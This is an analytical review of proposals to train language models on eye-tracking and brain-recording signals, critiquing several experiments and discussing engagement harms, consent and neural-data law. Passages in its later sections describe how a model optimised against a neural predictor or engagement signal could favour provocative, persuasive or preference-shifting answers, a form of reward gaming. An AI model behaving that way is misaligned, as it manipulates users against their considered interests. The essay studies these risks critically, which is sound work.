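Readers take in more than the word their eyes are resting on. In English they pick up information from about 3–4 letters to the left and 14–15 to the right. GazeReward ignores this and assigns each predicted reading time to a single token. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread it over the neighbouring tokens instead. A token at distance d receives a share proportional to

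exp(−d²/(2σ²))

with one value of σ for tokens on the left and another for those on the right. The reward model learns both values during training. In the most accurate version on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, the token just before the fixated one gets 46% of the fixated token's weight, and the token just after it gets 96%.

On OASST1, this raised that version's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%, averaged over six training runs. Lee and colleagues note that the learned shape leans to the right, as human attention does. But a symmetrical spread reached 74.2%, so the resemblance to human readers added little or nothing. On HelpSteer2, the learned shape leaned to the left.

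Smoothing may simply make training more stable. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 4.9 percentage points without smoothing and 1.3 with it. The 4.9-point figure also raises doubts about the original GazeReward results. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 0.6 points for nearly the same setup, but from three runs. If Lee's figure is closer to the truth, much of the 3.8-point advantage over text alone in that setup could be due to chance.

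Lee and colleagues compare their method with GazeReward, not with a text-only model, so their results don't measure how much gaze contributes. Their largest improvement, from 65.7% to 74.2%, was on UltraFeedback, where an AI model rated the answers. The spread-out reading times therefore can't have helped there by reflecting how a human annotator read the answers.

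## What brain recordings add to text

Eye movements show where a reader looked but reveal little about how the reader felt. Brain recordings may measure this more directly, and Donoso's case for using them depends on whether they contain information about people's evaluations that people's answers leave out.

### When scans forecast better than choices

Some of the best evidence that brain recordings can add to text comes from neuroforecasting, which uses the brain activity of a small group to forecast what a much larger group will do. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people with fMRI while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, helped to predict each person's own decisions. But only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast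 which projects would raise their money on the website weeks later, which the participants' own decisions did not. A second study by the same researchers found the same pattern.

Averaged brain scans could predict a project's general appeal better than the same people's choices, even though each scan is very noisy, if the choices also reflect something peculiar to the group. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose general appeal has a variance of 1 across projects, and a trait of the group, such as being students with little money, adds a variance of 4 to the participants' decisions. Even if we measure their average decision perfectly, it will correlate with general appeal at only 1/√5, or 0.45. Now suppose a scan reflects only general appeal, plus noise with a variance of 30. One person's scan correlates with general appeal at only 0.18, but averaging 30 people's scans reduces the noise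 variance to 1 and raises the correlation to 0.71.

In this example, we could also solve the problem by asking a more representative group of people what they would fund. In a 2025 follow-up, Genevsky, Lester Tong and Knutson reported that forecasts from brain activity depended less on how well the sample represented the market than forecasts from choices did. That makes scans useful when a representative sample is hard to find, but a developer who can hire a thousand varied annotators needs them less.

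These studies support Donoso's central hypothesis, because the recordings contained evaluative information that the same people's answers left out. But they don't show that a language model needs this information. A model could learn which projects attract money directly from the project pages of thousands of earlier campaigns and the amounts they raised. The scans would have to improve on that model's forecasts, which is harder than improving on the decisions of 30 people.

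### Adding a brain signal to the reward

Donoso proposes a training objective that would use such signals. He calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain, and the language model's training would maximise

J = E[ r(x,y) + α·b(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes, and E means the average over many prompts and answers. The other terms are:

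- r(x,y) is the ordinary reward model's score.
- b(x,y) is a single number derived from brain activity related to valuation. It might come from the ventral striatum or from parts of the prefrontal cortex that respond to how much a person values something.
- α sets how much the brain signal counts.
- The last term is the penalty for drifting from the original model. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets how heavy the penalty is.

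With α at zero, this is much the same objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The choice of α can matter a great deal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a careful answer or an exciting one. The careful answer scores 0.5 points higher with the reward model, and the exciting one scores 1 point higher on the brain signal. With β at 0.5, the model that maximizes the objective would give the careful answer 73% of the time if α is 0, 60% if α is 0.3, and 27% if α is 1. The formula doesn't determine which of these is right, so a developer would need some other measure of what people want in order to choose α.

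The method also needs a neural predictor, a model that estimates the brain response a new answer would evoke. During this stage of training, the language model keeps writing answers that nobody has read, and scanning a person reading each one would be impractical.

Like GazeReward's gaze predictor, a neural predictor receives only text, so it can't detect what a particular annotator felt. It can still carry general lessons from recordings into training. Whether those lessons are new depends on how the brain signal relates to the reward. Suppose

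b = c·r + u

where c·r is the part of the signal that rises and falls with the reward model's score, and u is everything else. The total reward then becomes

r + α·b = (1 + αc)·r + α·u

If α is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the first part is 1.2 times the ordinary reward. Multiplying the reward by 1.2 has the same effect as cutting the drift penalty by a sixth, which a developer can do without brain data, so only u can add something new.

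u also contains the predictor's mistakes. Training searches for answers with a high total, so it will tend to find those that the predictor overrates. u may also reflect something other than value. Donoso lists studies linking the ventral striatum to novelty, effort and the confirmation of a rule as well as to reward, and he acknowledges that inferring a mental process from activity in one region is not straightforward. He suggests recording several regions at once to control for the alternatives.

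Other versions of his proposal would rely less on treating the signal as a reward. For example, a confidence signal could determine how much each rating counts. The reward model could also learn to predict brain responses alongside ratings, without rewarding the language model for producing those responses. This fits better with the simplified model by Lewis and colleagues, in which recordings help a learner identify which input features to ignore.

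Donoso offers all of this as a framework and has not tested it. Several experiments by other researchers test parts of it.

### Film reviews and EEG

The closest test so far comes from Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, who trained a language model on preferences that they had inferred partly from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a public collection that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. The experiment had three steps:

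1. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones and treated the positive sentence as the preferred text. They trained a decoder, based on Llama 3 8B, to give the preferred text a higher score. For each word it received the usual text representation and 840 numbers from the EEG.
2. They applied the decoder to sentences it had not trained on and recorded which text in each pair scored higher. Rotating which tenth of the sentences they held back gave them 3,640 test pairs.
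3. They used these inferred preferences to train GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, to write more positive film reviews. The training method was direct preference optimization.

They also trained decoders with text alone, and with random noise in place of the EEG. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each decoder got right.

| Decoder | Text only | Text and EEG | Text and noise |
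|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.4 |

EEG improves one model by 3.6 percentage points and the other by 2.5. The noise version had inputs of the same size, so extra inputs and parameters alone don't explain the gain.

Noise is still a fairly weak control. As with GazeReward, the extra input might have helped only by marking long or unusual words, which random numbers can't do. A better test would give the decoder real EEG from the wrong sentences, which would keep the general character of the signal but remove its connection to the text. Another test could replace the EEG with word lengths and reading times to show whether the brain recording was needed.

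More training text would very likely have helped more than EEG did. The treebank contains nearly 12,000 labelled sentences, but each decoder trained on only about 360. Before 2020, ordinary text classifiers trained on the full treebank could already separate its positive sentences from its negative ones with over 90% accuracy. Harada and Oseki's task is somewhat harder because it also includes neutral sentences, but the text-only score of 79% mostly reflects how little text the decoder was trained on.

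The experiment also didn't measure what the readers preferred. The labels came from the treebank, and participants were asked to identify the sentiment of one sentence at a time. A reader can recognise that a reviewer loved a film the reader would hate. If EEG helped to detect that recognition, it recorded comprehension rather than the reader's own evaluation of the film.

In the last step, Harada and Oseki compared preferences from the EEG decoder, the text-only decoder, and people's ratings. Only 47 sentences had human ratings, so they limited all three sources to the 506 pairs those sentences gave. GPT-4o judged which of the resulting models wrote more positive reviews. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better.

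We can't learn much about the quality of the preferences from this comparison, because positive text is usually preferred in all three sources and GPT-2 only had to learn to write positively. When a prompt opened with the question of whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something, the EEG-trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film. A model could learn this habit even from labels with many mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one task and that the method may not work with larger models.

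Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, used EEG from the same public collection to adjust how much Llama 3.2 3B attended to each word, without training the model further. Performance on reading comprehension tasks rose by 0.4–1.4 percentage points. As a stricter control, they tried shuffled and misaligned recordings. These did not produce the gain, so it depended on the EEG lining up with the words. Averages over many readers worked particularly well, so the useful part of the signal was probably shared across readers.

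They may have shared something quite simple. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity, to look for the main ways in which people's responses to words vary. Andric then found matching directions inside language models. Pushing a model along these directions changed its output, but the most robust direction was linked to how common a word is, which anyone can count from text. A small gain from correctly aligned EEG could therefore come from word frequency, which shuffling would also scramble.

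### Watching a machine make mistakes

Brain signals might be more useful where people watch a machine act and have no time to comment on every move. When a person notices a mistake, EEG picks up a brief electrical response called an error-related potential. Researchers have used this response since at least 2010 to guide robots and game-playing programs. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) mentions several studies in which these signals made training more efficient.

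A machine can learn something from a noisy error detector if the same situation comes up repeatedly. Suppose a robot makes a mistake on 10% of its moves, and a detector catches 80% of the mistakes but also raises a false alarm on 20% of the correct moves. Out of 1,000 moves, it raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are real. But if the same move sets off the alarm three times, and the detector's errors are independent, the probability that the move is a mistake rises to 88%. Chatbots rarely repeat an answer exactly, so a developer would need a model to combine alarms across similar answers.

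Even with a robot, the relevant alternative to EEG is a button that a person can press when something goes wrong. Where that is possible, the person's response is more accurate than the EEG detector's, though it takes some effort and attention. The advantage of EEG has to come from saving that effort or from catching mistakes the person would not have reported.

Santaniello and colleagues instead used fNIRS, which is less affected by movement. They recruited 25 people to watch or control two simple games, Flappy Bird and Lunar Lander, and a simulated robot arm that had to place a cube. In the watching tasks, the program played well at first, then at random began to play badly. The researchers trained classifiers on blood flow at the front of the brain to predict how well the program or participant was doing.

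They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The rows for new participants show averages over the six combinations of game and role.

| Tested on | Two levels of play | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it was trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group it was trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New participants | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New participants, after training on 20% of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
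| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

For new participants, the classifiers did no better than guessing. A little data from each new participant helped, but not enough to make the signal reliable. This is a serious obstacle for Donoso's neural predictor, which would have to be trained on some people's recordings and then work for everyone.

The better results may also be overestimates. Each recording was cut into windows of about 5–7 seconds that began every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some windows were used for training and their neighbours for testing, a classifier could do well by recognising the moment a window came from. Blood flow also responds several seconds after an event, and by then the bird in Flappy Bird has passed or hit another pipe.

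Santaniello and colleagues did not use the signals to train a program, so they have not yet shown that the signals improve performance. Their labels came from the program's actual performance, not from what the participants thought of it. A computer can score play in these games by itself, which makes them convenient for testing but means that a brain signal would add nothing.

Pictures may be a better case, because a viewer's reaction to an image is quick and hard to put into words. Donoso cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. He says it may be the first experimental foundation for using neural signals in alignment. To support his objective, the EEG would have to improve on a click or a rating from the same viewer, and on EEG recorded while that viewer looked at a different picture.

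### Fine-tuning speech and language models

A different approach is to fine-tune a model so that its internal activity predicts brain recordings, in the hope that it also improves on other tasks. The recordings serve as additional training targets, so nobody has to interpret them as approval or disapproval.

In 2019 Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe fine-tuned BERT to predict fMRI and MEG recordings from people reading a story. The fine-tuned model became better at predicting brain activity, including that of people whose recordings were not used in training. Its performance on ordinary language tasks did not suffer or clearly improve.

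Speech models have gained more from brain recordings. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI from people listening to stories, and reported in 2025 that the models improved on a range of other tasks. The models' internal activity also came to depend more on the meaning of the words and less on their sound. Donoso finds it encouraging that eight participants were enough.

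That success may not carry over to text. Speech models learn mostly from audio and are often weak on meaning, which left room for brain recordings to improve them. Text already contains a lot of information about meaning, and most recorded speech can be transcribed cheaply. A fair comparison would be to fine-tune the same speech models to match a language model's internal activity for the same stories. If that worked as well, the brain recordings would have been a more expensive way to give speech models information that text already contains.

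The amount of data is also tiny compared with a training corpus. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two public fMRI datasets that are among the largest in data per participant. The smaller has 1,211 brain images per person, which cover about 40 minutes of reading. The larger has 4,028 images for the reading condition from each of six people. In the smaller dataset, a word appeared every half-second and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covers four words. This makes it hard to work out which word produced a response when training a model on the data.

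### Logic puzzles in a scanner

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) make the most ambitious claim for current language models in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*. They used fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 logic problems. Some problems were about categories (if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink?), and others were about order, such as who is slower than whom. The made-up words kept people from relying on what they knew about the world. The participants got 86.4% right on average, and ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored from 71.4% to 97.1%.

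Xiao and colleagues first tested whether the models' internal activity could predict the recordings. The predictions reached 76% of an estimated ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27% within either type of problem. Much of the higher figure therefore came from telling the two types apart, as the researchers acknowledge. The ceiling was a correlation of only about 0.26, so 76% of it is roughly 0.20.

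They then used the recordings to change the models. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a formula y ≈ Wx + k that predicts a participant's brain activity y from the model's internal activity x on the same problem.
2. Take a problem that the participant got right and the model got wrong. Find the change in x that would make Wx more similar to the recorded y.
3. Either push the model's activity in that direction while it answers, or train the model so that its activity moves that way by itself.

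Pushing the activity corrected every wrong answer in six models, but the test was lenient. The procedure checked the answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was right. Each problem had recordings from up to ten people, and success with any one of them counted. The answers were only "True" or "False", so a big enough push in any of many directions would correct a wrong answer. When Xiao and colleagues applied a similar procedure to answers that were already right, the widest permitted push turned 37.6% of them wrong.

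The recordings did seem to matter, though. Random signals and random directions corrected fewer answers within the same limits, and recordings from brain regions involved in reasoning worked better than those from language regions. An average of the successful directions also improved four of the six models on new problems, without access to the answers.

Training is the more useful test of what brain recordings add. Xiao and colleagues trained each model on the correct answers to the 70 problems, with and without the brain objective, and tested it on new problems. Adding the brain objective raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with gains between 0.5 and 6.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 13 points comes from one model on a different type of logic problem, and is the difference between the best of five runs with brain data and the best of five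 without.

When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers, the additional objective still improved on training with answers alone, so some of the average gain did not come from brain data. Real recordings helped significantly more, so they probably contributed something, but less than the full 2.2 points. Real recordings matched to the wrong problems would be a stricter control than random numbers, for the same reason as with Harada and Oseki's EEG.

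The brain-guided versions also involved choices that training on answers alone did not. Xiao and colleagues varied the weight of the brain objective between models, used a different measure of similarity for two of them because it worked slightly better, and started one from a version that had already been trained with brain guidance. For three models, they left out the three participants whose recordings had been least effective. When the gains are a few points, such choices could account for part of them.

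Xiao and colleagues include a comparison with extra text, which is rare in this field. They added between 32 and 192 computer-generated problems to the training of one model, Mistral 7B, and the brain objective still helped at every amount. But they used only one random seed per comparison, and 192 problems is very few. A short program can write thousands of these puzzles with guaranteed correct answers, as the researchers' own program did for the tests. In the model by Lewis and colleagues, recordings matter less as labels accumulate, and labels for logic puzzles are among the easiest to produce.

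Results were similar in a second dataset, in which 20 people compared pairs of shapes and textures and the models received written descriptions of the pictures. Brain guidance corrected about 80% of the models' wrong answers and again improved on training with answers alone. For that training, Xiao and colleagues selected ten participants partly by how well their recordings had corrected the models, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

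Training improved the models' reasoning but did not make them more like people in general. Their internal activity did not consistently predict the recordings better than before by the usual measure. The experiment is evidence about competence on problems with correct answers. Donoso makes a related proposal to guide a model's written reasoning with signals of how reliable a person finds their current line of thought. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, because they used one summary of brain activity per problem and fMRI is too slow to follow the individual steps.

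### Moral judgements

Moral judgement is much closer to what Donoso wants to capture, since it requires people to evaluate something. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested whether fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements could improve a model's moral judgements. The recordings came from a 2013 study in which participants read descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each from 1 to 4.

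Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four relatively small BERT-type models, with 108 to 864 million parameters. They trained them on ETHICS, a set of written scenarios labeled for whether an action is wrong, either alone or together with the brain recordings. For the recordings, each model had to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of a scenario. They tried several ways of choosing which moments of the recording to use, and ran 450 rounds of fine-tuning in total.

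The table gives average accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test. The last two columns give the brain score, which is the correlation between the brain activity a model predicts and the activity recorded.

| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before fine-tuning | Brain score after ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
| BERT large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
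| RoBERTa large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Two models did slightly better with the recordings and two did worse. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the recordings did not consistently improve accuracy over training on ETHICS alone. Training on only the recordings did not consistently improve accuracy either.

The results were too variable to rule out a small benefit. RoBERTa had only four runs with both kinds of data, and the interval for their accuracy ran from 53% to 91%. A real gain of two points, like the one Xiao and colleagues report for logic, would be undetectable here. The drop for DeBERTa is equally unreliable because it comes from comparing nine runs with three.

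The brain scores, which measure how well a model predicts brain activity on new examples, are more informative. Fine-tuning on the recordings did not significantly raise any of them. The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. If a model doesn't learn what is in the recordings, its moral judgements can't show whether the recordings contain anything useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this method failed with this amount of data, but only weak evidence about moral information in the brain.

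Karpov and colleagues think larger datasets and better fine-tuning might succeed. A simpler comparison to make first is with a model trained on the text and the ratings that participants gave every action in the scanner, since ratings can be collected without equipment. This model would show how much of people's moral judgement their answers already reveal, and adding the scans would have to improve on it.

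## Whether a model should be trained on involuntary reactions

Even if better scanners and larger samples let a developer record how strongly a person reacts to every sentence a chatbot writes, there would still be a case against training on the recordings, because people can react strongly to things they don't endorse. They laugh at jokes they think are cruel and slow down to stare at car crashes. A model that learned to produce whatever causes such reactions could serve people worse even if it matched their brains more closely.

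### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something, the urge to get it, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. In 1989 Kent Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson showed in rats that wanting can be lost while liking remains. They destroyed most of the nerve fibres that carry dopamine to the striatum. The rats stopped eating on their own, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they still licked their lips as rats normally do at sweet tastes.

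Endorsing something differs from wanting or liking it, because it means judging on reflection that the thing is worth having. A smoker can want a cigarette, barely enjoy it, and wish they had never started. Donoso suggests the ventral striatum as one source for a value signal, but this region is a major target of the dopamine system. A strong response there may mean that someone wants more of an answer, but it doesn't show that they like or endorse it.

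### Potato chips and session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after the guests empty it. Some of the guests who ate the chips may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. The user views items one at a time. While the considered self is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item there is a probability 1 − q that the considered self has had enough. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the considered self can leave. On average, a user who visits the platform gets

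items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, raising p has these effects:

| Chance of being hooked (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

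In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 4, so the considered self stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only p, the longest sessions always occur where the benefit reaches zero. The platform can't detect this from session length. If it had instead raised q to 0.933 and left p at 0, the user would also have viewed 15 items, but with a benefit of 7.5.

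Immediate appeal isn't always harmful in this model. If more tempting items were also more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + p, the benefit would grow until p reached about 0.68 and then decline.

In the model, the platform aims to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating their behaviour as preference. Brain recordings could help if they distinguished an item's value from its pull. If a developer used a recording that mostly picked up the pull as a reward, the harm would get worse. The model is also built on the debatable assumption that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, since people can be too strict with themselves.

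### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) provides the best evidence that behaviour and considered judgement diverge at scale. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

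Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

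The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. In Twitter's experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So the algorithm raised engagement while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and its tweets made them happier as well as angrier, so engagement was of some use as a guide. Replying and retweeting are voluntary, so the study is only indirect evidence about bodily reactions. Lingering on a tweet is probably the form of engagement closest to a bodily reaction.

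What people say they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person had rated most highly. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

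A later experiment, covering about 20 million posts over two months, compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that diversifying feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Users may therefore lose little by giving up some of the reactions that toxic posts provoke.

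### Preferences as the wrong target

Kleinberg and Milli treat satisfying considered preferences as the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this too in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, often for a particular situation, and that scoring each option leaves those values and reasons out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

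The standard model of choice, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case, assumes that people usually pick what they value more and sometimes make random errors. But people also make systematic errors, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that we cannot distinguish errors from goals by behaviour alone, even if we favour simpler explanations. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. We rule out the second explanation because of what we already believe about people.

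Another argument is that preferences change, sometimes because of an oppressive or addictive environment. An AI system that aims to satisfy someone's current preferences may also have an incentive to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough in narrow tasks like travel planning or maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

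Agreeing on the standards is difficult. Developers must also check whether a model meets them, which again requires human judgement. Some preference labels already supply that judgement, since an annotator who judges how well an answer follows instructions is applying a standard rather than reporting a personal taste.

Under this position, brain recordings might still provide evidence about how people construct their preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an ambitious assistant would have to learn. But the position rules out treating a reaction as the goal, because people have even fewer reasons behind a reaction than behind a click.

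### Signals as a supplement

Donoso can reply that he would still use what people say, since he describes brain data as "a complement, rather than a replacement" for ordinary training data. The objection applies more directly to Harada and Oseki, who present EEG recorded during reading as a way to eliminate explicit labels.

Even a signal that only supplements annotators' choices can change which answer wins. Suppose six annotators choose answer A hesitantly and four choose answer B with confidence. A wins with 60% if all choices count equally, but if a developer gives hesitant choices half the weight, A's share falls to 43% and B wins. This is an improvement if the six were guessing, but if they hesitated because they had noticed a difficult trade-off, the developer has reduced the influence of the most careful annotators.

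Proponents also hope to detect answers that people gave inattentively or under pressure. A timer is often enough to detect inattention, because nobody can read two 300-word answers in four seconds. Pressure is harder to detect, because signs of stress do not reveal its cause. It is safer to use either signal to flag the judgement and ask the person again, so that people still decide the answers.

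### When the answer and the reaction conflict

Dana gave up gambling two years ago. She asks a chatbot what to do on a free Saturday and compares two answers. Answer A suggests a walk and a film. Answer B suggests the same film and mentions a big horse race, with the odds for the favourite. Her eyes keep returning to the odds and her palms sweat, but she chooses A.

| Position | What the model should learn from this |
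|---|---|
| Brain signals can be part of the reward | A or B, depending on the weight of the signal |
| Text carries enough | A, with the reason available from what former gamblers have written |
| The label asks too little | A, and by how much and why, if someone asks her |
| Reactions are the wrong target | A, whatever her body did |

In the first row, a signal from the ventral striatum would probably favour B, and so would Donoso's combined reward if the signal had enough weight. He could avoid this by using a different signal, perhaps one related to self-control, but he would choose it because he already knew A was the right answer.

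Dana's reaction is still worth knowing about, because a model that can predict it could leave out the odds when talking to someone in her position. But a bookmaker's chatbot could use the same prediction to bring her back to betting. So the strongest version of the fourth position allows a model to learn what people's reactions are, and objects only to rewarding it for causing them.

Sometimes a person's stated answer is less trustworthy than their involuntary reaction. Suppose Sam's employer expects him to approve cautious refusals. He reads a chatbot's refusal to help someone who has described being beaten at home, feels upset, and approves it. A developer who sees only the label would conclude that the refusal was good. A recording of Sam's reaction would show that he was upset, but not whether the refusal or the description of the violence upset him. Asking him in private, with no consequences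 for his job, would probably settle that.

### Training against a neural predictor

Reinforcement learning would make a conflict like Dana's more serious, because it trains the model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose a neural predictor's score is the sum of three independent parts: how good the answer is, how provocative it is, and the predictor's own error. Each part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model writes 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will on average be 1.45 points better and 1.45 points more provocative than a typical one, and the predictor's error will add another 1.45 points to its score. If a point of provocation harms the reader more than a point of quality helps, the chosen answer will on average be worse for the reader than a typical one.

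A perfect predictor would remove the error, but quality and provocation would then both rise by about 1.8. New recordings would show where the predictor had overrated an answer, but they wouldn't expose this problem, because a provoked reaction is real and would appear in the scanner as predicted. To notice the harm, a developer needs other evidence, such as people's considered judgements or what happened to them later.

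Ordinary reward models have a similar weakness. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against one of these, the score it gave kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. The two scores diverged less when the reward model was trained on more comparisons. That is discouraging for neural predictors, which would have to learn from recordings of a few dozen people.

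Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, use reinforcement learning with live feedback from a scanner to find the stimuli that best evoke a chosen brain response. This is a sensible way to study the brain, because nobody assumes that the winning stimulus is good for the person in the scanner. But a developer who uses a similar search to improve a chatbot's answers does assume something similar, that the answers evoking the chosen response most strongly are good for the user.

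### Empathy and persuasion

Reinforcement learning from brain feedback, a proposal from 2026, would make a listener's EEG part of a language model's reward. The premise is that current models learn what to say but not how it affects the listener from moment to moment. Training would begin with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, followed by calibration of a system that estimates the listener's mental state from EEG, and then reinforcement learning. The reward would combine a measure of "cognitive resonance", the model's accuracy in predicting the listener's state, and the application's own goal. The proposal includes a prototype and a plan for testing, and the hope is that models would keep the resulting skills when nobody is wearing a headset.

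They also raise the question of where empathic computing becomes persuasive computing. Their reward doesn't answer it, because a tutoring program and a sales program could use the same signals for different goals. Even the reward for accurate prediction is ambiguous, because a model could earn it by understanding the listener or by sticking to messages that affect nearly everyone the same way, such as frightening ones.

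Persuasion researchers are looking for related signals. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging data reveals a common currency for effective communication* describes how researchers analyzed 16 sets of brain scans to find what effective messages in marketing, politics and public health have in common. If a model were rewarded for evoking such signals, training would make it more persuasive whether or not its messages were true.

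The distinction is clearest when the listener has set the goal and someone can check the result. If a patient wants to understand how to take a medicine, a model could slow down when the EEG suggests confusion, and a few questions afterwards would show whether the patient understood. If the model instead used signs of fear to get the patient to buy something, the patient wouldn't have chosen that goal and might object on learning how the message was designed.

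### Whose reactions, and with what consent

Annotators can decide what to click, but they can't edit an involuntary reaction before handing it over. They would also find it hard to give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Donoso expects future discoveries to "retroactively" unlock new signals in existing brain recordings, and counts this as an advantage of collecting them now. For the people recorded, this means their data may one day reveal things that no consent form could have mentioned.

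The small samples also raise a question of fairness. If developers trained a reward on as few people as the 25 in the fNIRS study by Santaniello and colleagues, those people's reactions would stand in for everyone's. The instruments also work better on some people than on others. EEG electrodes make poorer contact through thick, curly hair. Dark hair and skin absorb more of the light that fNIRS depends on, and many people with metal implants can't have an MRI scan.

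Paid annotators may not feel free to refuse. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025, asks governments to make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, with an active opt-in and the right to stop at any time. It says employers should not share workers' neural data outside the business without explicit approval, which would directly affect annotation companies, whose business is passing data on to developers. It also covers eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance when these can reveal mental states.

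UNESCO's Recommendation is not legally binding. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it calls for states to prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and to restrict its use for "nudging", though legislators would have to decide what counts as manipulation or nudging.

Binding law is less consistent. Colorado and California were the first US states to add neural data to their privacy laws, in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it covers EEG but probably not response times or eye movements, even if a company uses them to estimate the same hesitation that EEG would measure. Colorado requires consent, but its law covers only neural data that a company uses or intends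 to use for identification, and it does not protect people acting as employees.

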